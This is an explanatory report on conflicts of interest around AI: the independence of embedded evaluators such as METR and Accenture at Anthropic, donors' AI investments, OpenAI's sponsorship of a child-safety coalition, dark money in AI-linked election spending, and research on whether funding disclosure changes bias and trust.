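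METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a general test much like the SEC's. Staff working on a risk assessment should write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment." METR promises to disclose conflicts that it can't remove. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff, who already trust their colleagues, have to imagine the outsider's reaction.

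### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what other companies did. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would welcome embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

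SE Gyges objects that a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR. METR also has only about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. These are good reasons not to treat embedded evaluators as a substitute for regulation. Gyges also calls the comparison with bank supervision a deliberate attempt to sabotage oversight, but offers no direct evidence of Amodei's motives. Even a small team without legal powers can still learn more from internal records than from a finished model.

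In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

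### Paying Accenture

Anthropic's first agreement under the plan was with Accenture, a large consulting company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work. Its staff will look for dangerous behavior in Anthropic's models and test their safeguards.

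*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluator's work directly, although the company says that money from a shared pool or from governments would be better. Anthropic says it is doing this because neither source exists yet. With pooled funding, several AI companies might pay into one fund and let an outside board choose the evaluators. A company that disliked a report could not then punish the evaluator by ending its contract. The evaluators might still avoid conclusions that would upset all the contributors, such as a recommendation to stop developing a whole class of models.

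Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps other companies adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could harm Accenture's consulting business as well as Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the same day as the agreement, opposes using evaluators that have other significant commercial business with AI companies, as Accenture appears to have.

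Accenture is less financially dependent on Anthropic than a nonprofit would be. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, less than 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Losing the contract would not threaten Accenture, but it might threaten Faculty, where the people who write the reports work.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR began working inside Anthropic in August, before Amodei's essay. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyze data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March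 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

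The redactions make METR's independence more important, because readers can't check the data themselves and METR says it often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because details of how it speeds up research would help competitors. But the company benefits from interpreting "confidential" broadly, and no neutral party reviews what it redacts.

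METR has criticized Anthropic in public, which counts against the idea that Anthropic controls it. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the company's use of a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's independence would face a harder test if it concluded that Anthropic should not release a model the company was about to sell.

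### Donors who own AI shares

Some critics say METR would not be independent even if Anthropic gave it no tokens and redacted nothing, because of its donors' investments. The simplest version of their argument is that the evaluator's main donor owns shares in an AI company, the evaluator depends on that donor, and this dependence makes its judgment of the company unreliable.

There is good evidence that important donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also supports METR. Neither METR's list of supporters nor its donation page mentions these investments.

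The size of the holdings is much less certain. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock that was worth $500 million in early 2025. The $7.7 billion figure is unconfirmed and may simply be the old figure scaled up, since the increase of about fifteenfold is close to the rise in Anthropic's value from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to roughly $1 trillion by September 2026. That calculation would ignore any shares sold and the effect of new shares issued to other investors. Private foundations must report their investments on their tax returns, which could eventually settle the matter, but the returns give only year-end values.

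An investor who gives shares to a foundation no longer profits from them personally, but the foundation benefits if they rise in value because it can make more grants.

The claim that METR depends on Good Ventures is the weakest part of the argument. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, through which Moskovitz and Tuna have made most of their donations. Bass is also wrong to write that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll," because METR takes no money from the company.

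SE Gyges makes a more careful case. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR split from. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. Some senior METR staff used to work at Coefficient. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

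The premise about dependence fits Epoch much better, because nearly all the donations Epoch itemizes came from Coefficient, which has its own AI investments.

An evaluator that depends on a donor may still gain little by softening a report to protect the value of the donor's shares. Suppose a foundation owns $5 billion of an AI company's stock and makes $500 million in grants a year, including $5 million to an evaluator. The evaluator publishes a highly critical report on the company, and the share price falls by 4%. The foundation loses $200 million on paper. If it then cut every grant by 4%, the evaluator would lose $200,000.

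The evaluator has much more to fear if the report annoys the foundation's leaders, because they could cancel the whole $5 million. Their reaction would depend on their views about AI, which a list of the foundation's investments would not show. Leaders who fund evaluators because they fear dangerous AI might welcome the report despite the foundation's loss, while those who believe the company is the safest of the major developers might think the report would help less careful rivals.

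The auditing rules would not settle whether an evaluator is independent of a company whose shares its donor owns. They ban some indirect investments by auditors, such as a large stake held through a trust, but an evaluator doesn't own its donor's shares. The broader reasonable-investor test could still apply if one donor supplied most of the evaluator's budget and had most of its wealth in the company under review.

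### Whether evaluators look independent

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the study of undisclosed ties in social media research, extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum's members as a group. The paper maps connections among AI companies, charities and evaluators. According to the paper, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the forum. Longview also runs funds that support METR.

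Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the groups that inspected those companies. Few would think that routing the money through a charity made the inspectors independent. Bak-Coleman also argues that embedded evaluators are useful only if the public believes they are independent, so they need to avoid both influence and the appearance of it.

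A map of connections can show that influence is possible, but not how strong it is or which way it goes. Hedley, for example, left OpenAI and later helped organize a 2025 open letter urging state attorneys general to stop the company's restructuring, so the earlier job is hardly evidence of loyalty. Former employees are also among the few people who know where to look for problems inside a company.

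Bak-Coleman expects such replies, including that former employees have sold their shares or that donors have given theirs to charity, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. This convincingly explains why the public might distrust evaluators, but it is less convincing as evidence that their findings are wrong, because METR published criticisms of Anthropic while part of the same structure.

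Bak-Coleman applies METR's reasonable-outsider test to these wider connections. METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment, so a tester's shares in Anthropic would need an explanation, but a major donor's might not. METR could extend the policy by asking large donors about their AI investments and publishing the answers in its reports. Some donors might refuse, and METR would have to choose between their money and complete disclosure.

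Government funding would avoid some of these ties but could create others. A government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may rely on their models for defense. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of METR's funders, is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

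## Lobbying and election money with hidden sponsors

AI companies and their investors also spend money on lobbying and elections. US law requires more disclosure of this spending than of research funding, but the public reports usually name only whoever made the last payment. A company or wealthy donor can often avoid being named by paying through a nonprofit.

### What lobbying registers show

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbying firms and organizations with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists, the bills and issues they worked on, the parts of government they contacted, and the amount spent, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A firm can leave out a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter. The reports are useful for tracking a company's own lobbying. OpenAI spent about $3 million in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024, according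 to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

The reports are much less useful for finding out who funds a client. Suppose an AI company gives a policy nonprofit $1 million for general support, and the nonprofit pays a lobbying firm $60,000 to oppose a bill. The firm's report lists the nonprofit, the $60,000 and the bill. The firm has to name the company only if the company gave more than $5,000 that quarter toward the lobbying itself and actively took part in planning or supervising it. Policy papers and campaigns that ask the public to call their representatives also don't count as lobbying under the Act.

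The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires more detail but covers fewer people. Anyone who does political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or individual must register with the Justice Department and report the agreement, the payments and the work. A gift alone doesn't make the recipient an agent. If a foreign ministry gives a think tank $2 million for AI research and asks for nothing else, the think tank generally doesn't have to register. If the ministry also asks it to persuade members of Congress to relax export controls on chips, the think tank probably does have to register. Lobbyists for foreign companies can usually file the less detailed lobbying reports instead, provided no foreign government is behind the work. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for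 conduct resembling traditional espionage.

The European Union's Transparency Register collects information about who funds think tanks and nonprofits. Organizations must join it for certain activities, such as meeting European commissioners. Companies estimate what they spend on lobbying. Groups that don't represent commercial interests instead report their total budget and main types of funding, and name each contributor that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. An institute with a €2 million budget would have to name an AI company that gave it €250,000, but not one that gave €150,000. The register doesn't require groups to trace money to its original source, so if the €250,000 came through a foundation, only the foundation would be named.

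### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In early 2026, several child-safety groups learned that OpenAI was paying for a coalition that had asked for their support. The dispute grew out of a California ballot measure. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had been promoting rival measures on chatbots and children. On January 9, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the act. That is more than three times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025.

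OpenAI was open about the alliance at this stage. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He said building trust was important for the company's "societal license to be able to operate."

OpenAI's role was much less obvious in the messages to possible allies. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense," and OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of a flyer, according to Mysterium VPN's company blog, which summarizes reporting by The San Francisco Standard. After Common Sense Media met with opponents that month, the backers put the measure on hold and began negotiating with the legislature. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities,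 which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial" (Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*). Neither the coalition's homepage nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI.

Some of the groups said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved. The Standard found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, and two of the coalition's 14 members resigned. One nonprofit leader did not accuse the organizers of lying but called their emails "pretty misleading." Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after learning of OpenAI's role. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its involvement but had received no reply by publication.

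The sponsor's identity mattered because OpenAI had a stake in how California regulated chatbots. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a March letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. EPIC argued that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. A group could support every item on the coalition's list and still not want to be associated with the company those families were suing. Gizmodo adds that Sam Altman heads a company that sells age verification, though it has no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's position.

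Some of the coverage overstated the facts. The title of Wilkins's article says OpenAI had secretly funded the nonprofits' work, but the article describes a coalition asking the nonprofits for endorsements.

### What California's Form 409 revealed

California requires a limited liability company (LLC) that sponsors a campaign committee to identify the LLC's main members, or owners, on Form 409. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), signed on January 22, covers OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The committee's name on the form begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI."

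The form then traces the ownership of OpenAI OpCo. OpenAI Global, LLC owns 99% of it and has put in $61 billion. Because OpenAI Global is also an LLC, the form must also list its members, Microsoft Corporation and OAI Corporation.

The ownership chain stops at Microsoft and OAI Corporation because both are corporations, and Form 409 requires tracing only through LLCs. The form doesn't list their owners or the size of their stakes in OpenAI Global. Microsoft's securities filings list its largest shareholders, but a reader would need other documents to connect OAI Corporation to the OpenAI Foundation, which the form doesn't mention. The form names only one person, Ann O'Leary, who signed it for OpenAI, so it identifies no beneficial owner.

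The main question for the child-safety groups, though, was who sponsored the committee, and its name already showed that. OpenAI signed the form before the February emails went out, and anyone could have looked up the committee in the state's records.

The groups could still truthfully say that they hadn't known. Their emails named Common Sense Media as the sponsor and the website didn't mention OpenAI, so they had little reason to search a campaign finance database. A group asked to endorse a list of priorities might not have realized that a campaign committee was involved. News coverage could also mislead. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, a phrase that makes the company sound like one member among many.

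OpenAI had reported the funding to the state, so "secretly" is the wrong word for it. But the complaint about the emails is fair, because the coalition could have named OpenAI in the first line. That would have helped the groups far more than disclosing another layer of corporate ownership on Form 409.

### How a nonprofit hides a super PAC's donors

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. It must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. A donor can avoid this by giving to a 501(c)(4) social welfare group first. Here is how it works with an invented group called Citizens for Tomorrow:

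1. An AI investor gives Citizens for Tomorrow $3 million for its general work.
2. Citizens for Tomorrow gives $2 million of its money to a super PAC.
3. The super PAC buys advertisements supporting a candidate. Its report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) lists Citizens for Tomorrow as the source of the $2 million.
4. Citizens for Tomorrow later files its tax return, and the public copy leaves out the investor's name.

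Every report in this example is accurate, but none names the investor. Political spending by groups that don't name their donors is often called dark money. The law bars donors from making contributions in someone else's name, so the investor could be breaking the law by telling Citizens for Tomorrow to pass the money on, but the public reports wouldn't reveal that conversation. A 501(c)(4) also can't have elections as its main purpose, which many lawyers take to mean that it can spend almost half its money on them.

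A super PAC can delay naming a donor until after the election. Super PACs' last regular reports before the November 3, 2026 election covered money received up to October 14. They had to report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but could wait to name later donors until a report due on December 3. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, describes outside groups waiting until after October 14 for this reason.

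These methods are also common outside AI. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, calculated that nonprofits with undisclosed donors had put $1.4 billion into the 2026 midterms by mid-October, counting gifts to super PACs and the nonprofits' own election spending. In one case, Democratic super PACs reported at least $26 million from a weeks-old nonprofit (Political Wire, *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny*, 2026). A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about it.

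### The two sides in AI election spending

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a larger figure, more than $180 million, because it counts donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts to nonprofits, rather than super PAC spending on races.

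| Group | Legal form | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Its donors and what they gave | Who ultimately received some of its payments |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | That Leading the Future funds it | Any other donors |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | $40 million from Anthropic; $24.3 million given to super PACs | The donors behind the $24.3 million |
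| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | Its three directors | Its donors |

Leading the Future's network raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and the firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The network gave $20 million each to Think Big, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

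Leading the Future is less open about its spending than about its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. According to the same summary, a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The federal ownership register has not covered such companies since the 2025 exemption.

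The published totals for the network also don't match. Koltai reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, which would leave $73 million of the $125 million. But Bot Mutiny reports only $34 million in cash across the network late in the campaign. The figures may cover different dates or committees. Stan reports that just over $20 million was left by the end of the elections.

Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, promotes the federal rules that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that the nonprofit almost certainly has donors besides Leading the Future, but that it isn't the network's main way of influencing elections.

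### Public First Action's unnamed donors

On the other side, the main source of election money is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which gives to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans), and Public First (bipartisan). The nonprofit's only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February (Anthropic, 2026) and added another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026), on the condition that neither gift pay for efforts to influence any candidate's election.

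This condition means the super PACs' money must have come from someone else. When Transformer made this point early in the campaign, Public First Action had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million. By the last reports before the election, the total had reached $24.3 million. Koltai breaks this down into $15.4 million for Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million for Defending Our Values and $1 million for Public First. The final total may be higher, because these reports leave out the last weeks of the campaign. The $24.3 million is less than 2% of the dark money Legum counted in the same period.

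Public First Action has many other supporters whom the public can't identify. It said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), so more than $60 million had come from others.

Anthropic's condition also does less to keep its money out of elections than it seems to. Suppose a group has raised $20 million and wants to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections. If Anthropic gives $20 million for education, the group can put all its other money into elections. None of Anthropic's money reaches a super PAC, but the gift may still increase election spending. The size of the increase depends on how much the group would have spent on education without the gift.

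Donors who give directly to Public First's super PACs appear in federal reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave one of them $1 million, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave directly. If they had given to Public First Action instead, the money could have reached the same super PACs without their names being disclosed.

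### How the groups defend their funding

Public First Action told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who supports the network, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard." Cohen had given $500,000 directly to a super PAC to counter the AI industry's political spending. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its first donation, saying "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards. It also said good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

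Cohen is right that the arrangement is common, and it is usually legal. The $24.3 million is about a quarter of what Public First Action appears to have raised, well below the half that many lawyers consider safe. But the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and wanting to match an opponent's spending doesn't explain why it needs to hide its donors when that opponent names its own. Transformer concedes that disclosing information about AI models serves a different purpose from disclosing donors, since the first helps the public judge the models' dangers and the second helps prevent corruption.

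Leading the Future has a published list of donors, but it can be hard to tell whom a donor represents. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity," and OpenAI says it isn't involved in the midterms. Federal reports still show OpenAI's name because they include donors' employers. The money is Brockman's own, but a candidate who benefits from it has good reason to care what OpenAI's president wants. Transformer reports that Leading the Future also received $100,000 from Perplex AI, a company legally separate from the AI company Perplexity, which is a federal contractor and so can't legally contribute to federal elections.

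Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, is harder to assess because its donors are unknown. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. A Utah filing lists three other people as its directors, including two executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks (Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*). The filing isn't evidence that Sacks or the firm funded the group.

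### What the money bought and what voters saw

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him in the Democratic primary, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Most of the money supported Bores, but he lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

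White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in competitive races went to losing candidates. The spending may still have had influence. White argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of them. Legislators may respond to that fear before any advertisement runs, though the defeats may have weakened it.

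Voters often couldn't tell that an advertisement was connected to AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also changed their message about Trump to suit each audience.

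The required notice on these advertisements names the super PAC but not the donors behind it. A voter in Utah could look up Think Big in federal records, find Leading the Future, and then find Brockman. A voter in Texas who saw an advertisement from Jobs and Democracy could trace most of the group's money to Public First Action but no further.

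## What disclosure does to bias and trust

Tracing a study or an advertisement to its funder is useful only if the information changes what people believe or do. Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*. The usual argument for it has four premises:

1. A study's funding carries information about how biased the study is likely to be.
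2. Readers will see who paid.
3. Readers will adjust their view of the results by about the right amount.
4. Researchers and funders will behave better if they expect their ties to become public.

If disclosure improves conduct, it would be justified even if few readers looked at funding statements. Otherwise, it helps only readers who notice the funding and know how to interpret it.

### How much less a sponsored result should count

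Suppose companies have built 200 safeguards for AI models, and half of them work. Independent tests pass 80 of the 100 good safeguards and 5 of the 100 bad ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a safeguard works should be about 94% confident after it passes, because 80 of the 85 safeguards that pass do work.

Now suppose the developers sponsor the tests, and choices about method or publication turn one in five failures into passes.

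| Who pays for the tests | Good safeguards that pass | Bad safeguards that pass | Chance that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent funder | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 94% |
| Developer | 84 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 78% |

A pass on a sponsored test should raise the reader's confidence in a safeguard by 28 percentage points, compared with 44 for an unsponsored test. A failure should count equally in either case, leaving about a 17% chance that the safeguard works.

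In this example, sponsored tests produce 1.27 times as many passes as independent ones, the same ratio that Cochrane's review found for favorable results in medicine. But a reader can't work out from this ratio alone how much to discount a result. If developers sponsored tests only of promising safeguards, of which 131 in 200 worked, unbiased tests would also produce about 108 passes, 97% of them correct. Medicine's funding effect may reflect both biased testing and the selection of promising treatments, and AI research has no comparable estimate.

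How much readers should discount industry-funded research also depends on the type of study. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri et al., 2025) combined 53 papers on industry sponsorship in medicine. Its results imply that if half of independent studies favored a product, about 56% of sponsored randomized trials and 96% of sponsored observational studies would too. The figure for observational studies is so high that it needs confirmation, but applying one discount to all industry-funded research would probably be too harsh on some studies and too lenient on others.

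### Whether readers see who paid

Many readers can't adjust for possible bias because they are never told about a study's industry ties. Kupferschmidt (2026) reports in *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* that nearly a third of social media studies in major journals had industry ties that the researchers should have disclosed but didn't.

A disclosure can also leave out what readers need to interpret it. Only 1.3% of the coronary stent articles that Weinfurt and colleagues checked described the authors' contributions. Readers of the rest couldn't tell whether an author with company ties had designed the trial or only commented on a draft. In economics, most authors' disclosure statements omit the terms of their access to data, so Barrios and colleagues had to look for those terms in the files that accompany each paper's data.

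An intermediary can make the funder harder to see. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged it $1 billion. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (Legg, Bero and Lewandowsky, 2024) surveyed 1,580 British adults, each of whom read about one organization's scientific work. Average trust was 4.66 for Philip Morris, 5.04 for the foundation and 5.79 for the charity Cancer Research UK. People who had read about the foundation trusted its findings and its scientists' honesty less after learning where its money came from, though their trust in the scientists' competence did not fall. A funding statement that named only the foundation would have left them with the more favorable view.

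Experts who choose what other people read seem to notice disclosures. In a study cited by Barrios and colleagues, Leuz and colleagues examined a service that recommends important new research to family doctors. Disclosing industry ties made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to be recommended. But when Barrios and colleagues compared citations in two economics journals, papers with conflicts were cited about as often as others in both. Readers may have overlooked the conflicts or cited papers they did not fully trust.

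### Whether readers adjust by the right amount

To test doctors' reactions, Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 internists in 2012 to read abstracts of trials of three invented drugs, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes. The trials had high, medium or low rigor, and the abstracts named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

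The doctors trusted rigorous trials more, but they trusted company-funded trials less, whatever their quality. According to Barrios and colleagues, they were half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial as one from an NIH-funded trial. This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought that rigor, not funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

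The doctors' reaction is easier to defend than the researchers suggest. An abstract can't show whether the company left other trials unpublished, so some skepticism is reasonable even about a rigorous trial. Prescribing is also a yes-or-no decision, and a fall in confidence from 94% to 78% could be enough to change it.

Other experiments with clinicians have had mixed results on whether disclosure has much effect. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found that hospital clinicians rated an invented antidepressant study 31% less credible when it disclosed several conflicts of interest. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists in which abstracts with an industry funding statement scored 4.64 for credibility and those without one scored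 4.76, a difference that could easily be chance. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect on French general practitioners either.

The strength of the disclosure may explain part of this disagreement, since several personal conflicts are more alarming than one line about funding. The Dutch psychiatrists were also more skeptical of positive results (rated 4.29) than negative ones (5.10), whoever had funded the trial. They may have assumed that companies fund most positive drug trials, in which case they learned little from the funding statement.

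Barrios and colleagues ran a larger survey of 1,500 Americans and two groups of economists. Participants read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them, then learned of a possible conflict of interest and reported how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%. The amount of money made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Control over the research mattered more. When a company that supplied data could review the paper before publication, trust fell by 52%, but when it had waived that right, trust rose by 12%.

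These percentages are less precise than they look because participants chose phrases, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall. Asking people how a disclosure changed their minds may also encourage them to report a change. In January 2026 the team registered a follow-up that avoids the second problem by showing each participant only one version of a description, with a target of 20,878 people (AEA RCT Registry).

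Barrios and colleagues argue that readers adjust their trust roughly as a rational person would. They used research on central banks' bond-buying, where papers by the banks' own employees report larger benefits. Their formula predicts a 16% fall in trust when readers learn that a paper has a central bank employee as an author. They compare this with the 14.5% fall in their survey for a government expert witness.

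The match is weaker than it seems. The 14.5% is the average of two results, 8% when the survey didn't mention the witness's pay and 21% when it did. The prediction also assumes a level of bias at which about 71% of conflicted papers would find a significant effect on economic output, but all of the central bank papers found one. Adjusting the formula to account for this raises the predicted fall to 26%.

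Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. When someone who had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company wrote a supermarket merger study, trust fell by 39% among finance specialists but by 23% among specialists in competition between firms. For a study of stock trading by someone with a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 15% among finance specialists and 36% among competition specialists. If AI researchers behave similarly, conference reviewers may be too lenient about industry ties like their own.

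### Whether disclosure improves conduct

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can make advice worse. In the study, some of the 147 students acted as estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars holding $18.16 on average. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed too high.

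| Average result | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses became less accurate.

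Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments.

One flaw in the coin experiment is that most students undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. In a dissertation of the same title, Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 participants, that used local house prices, which people judged more accurately. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, while those with one suggested $236,137 if it was undisclosed and $255,394 if they had to disclose it. The houses had sold for about $190,000.

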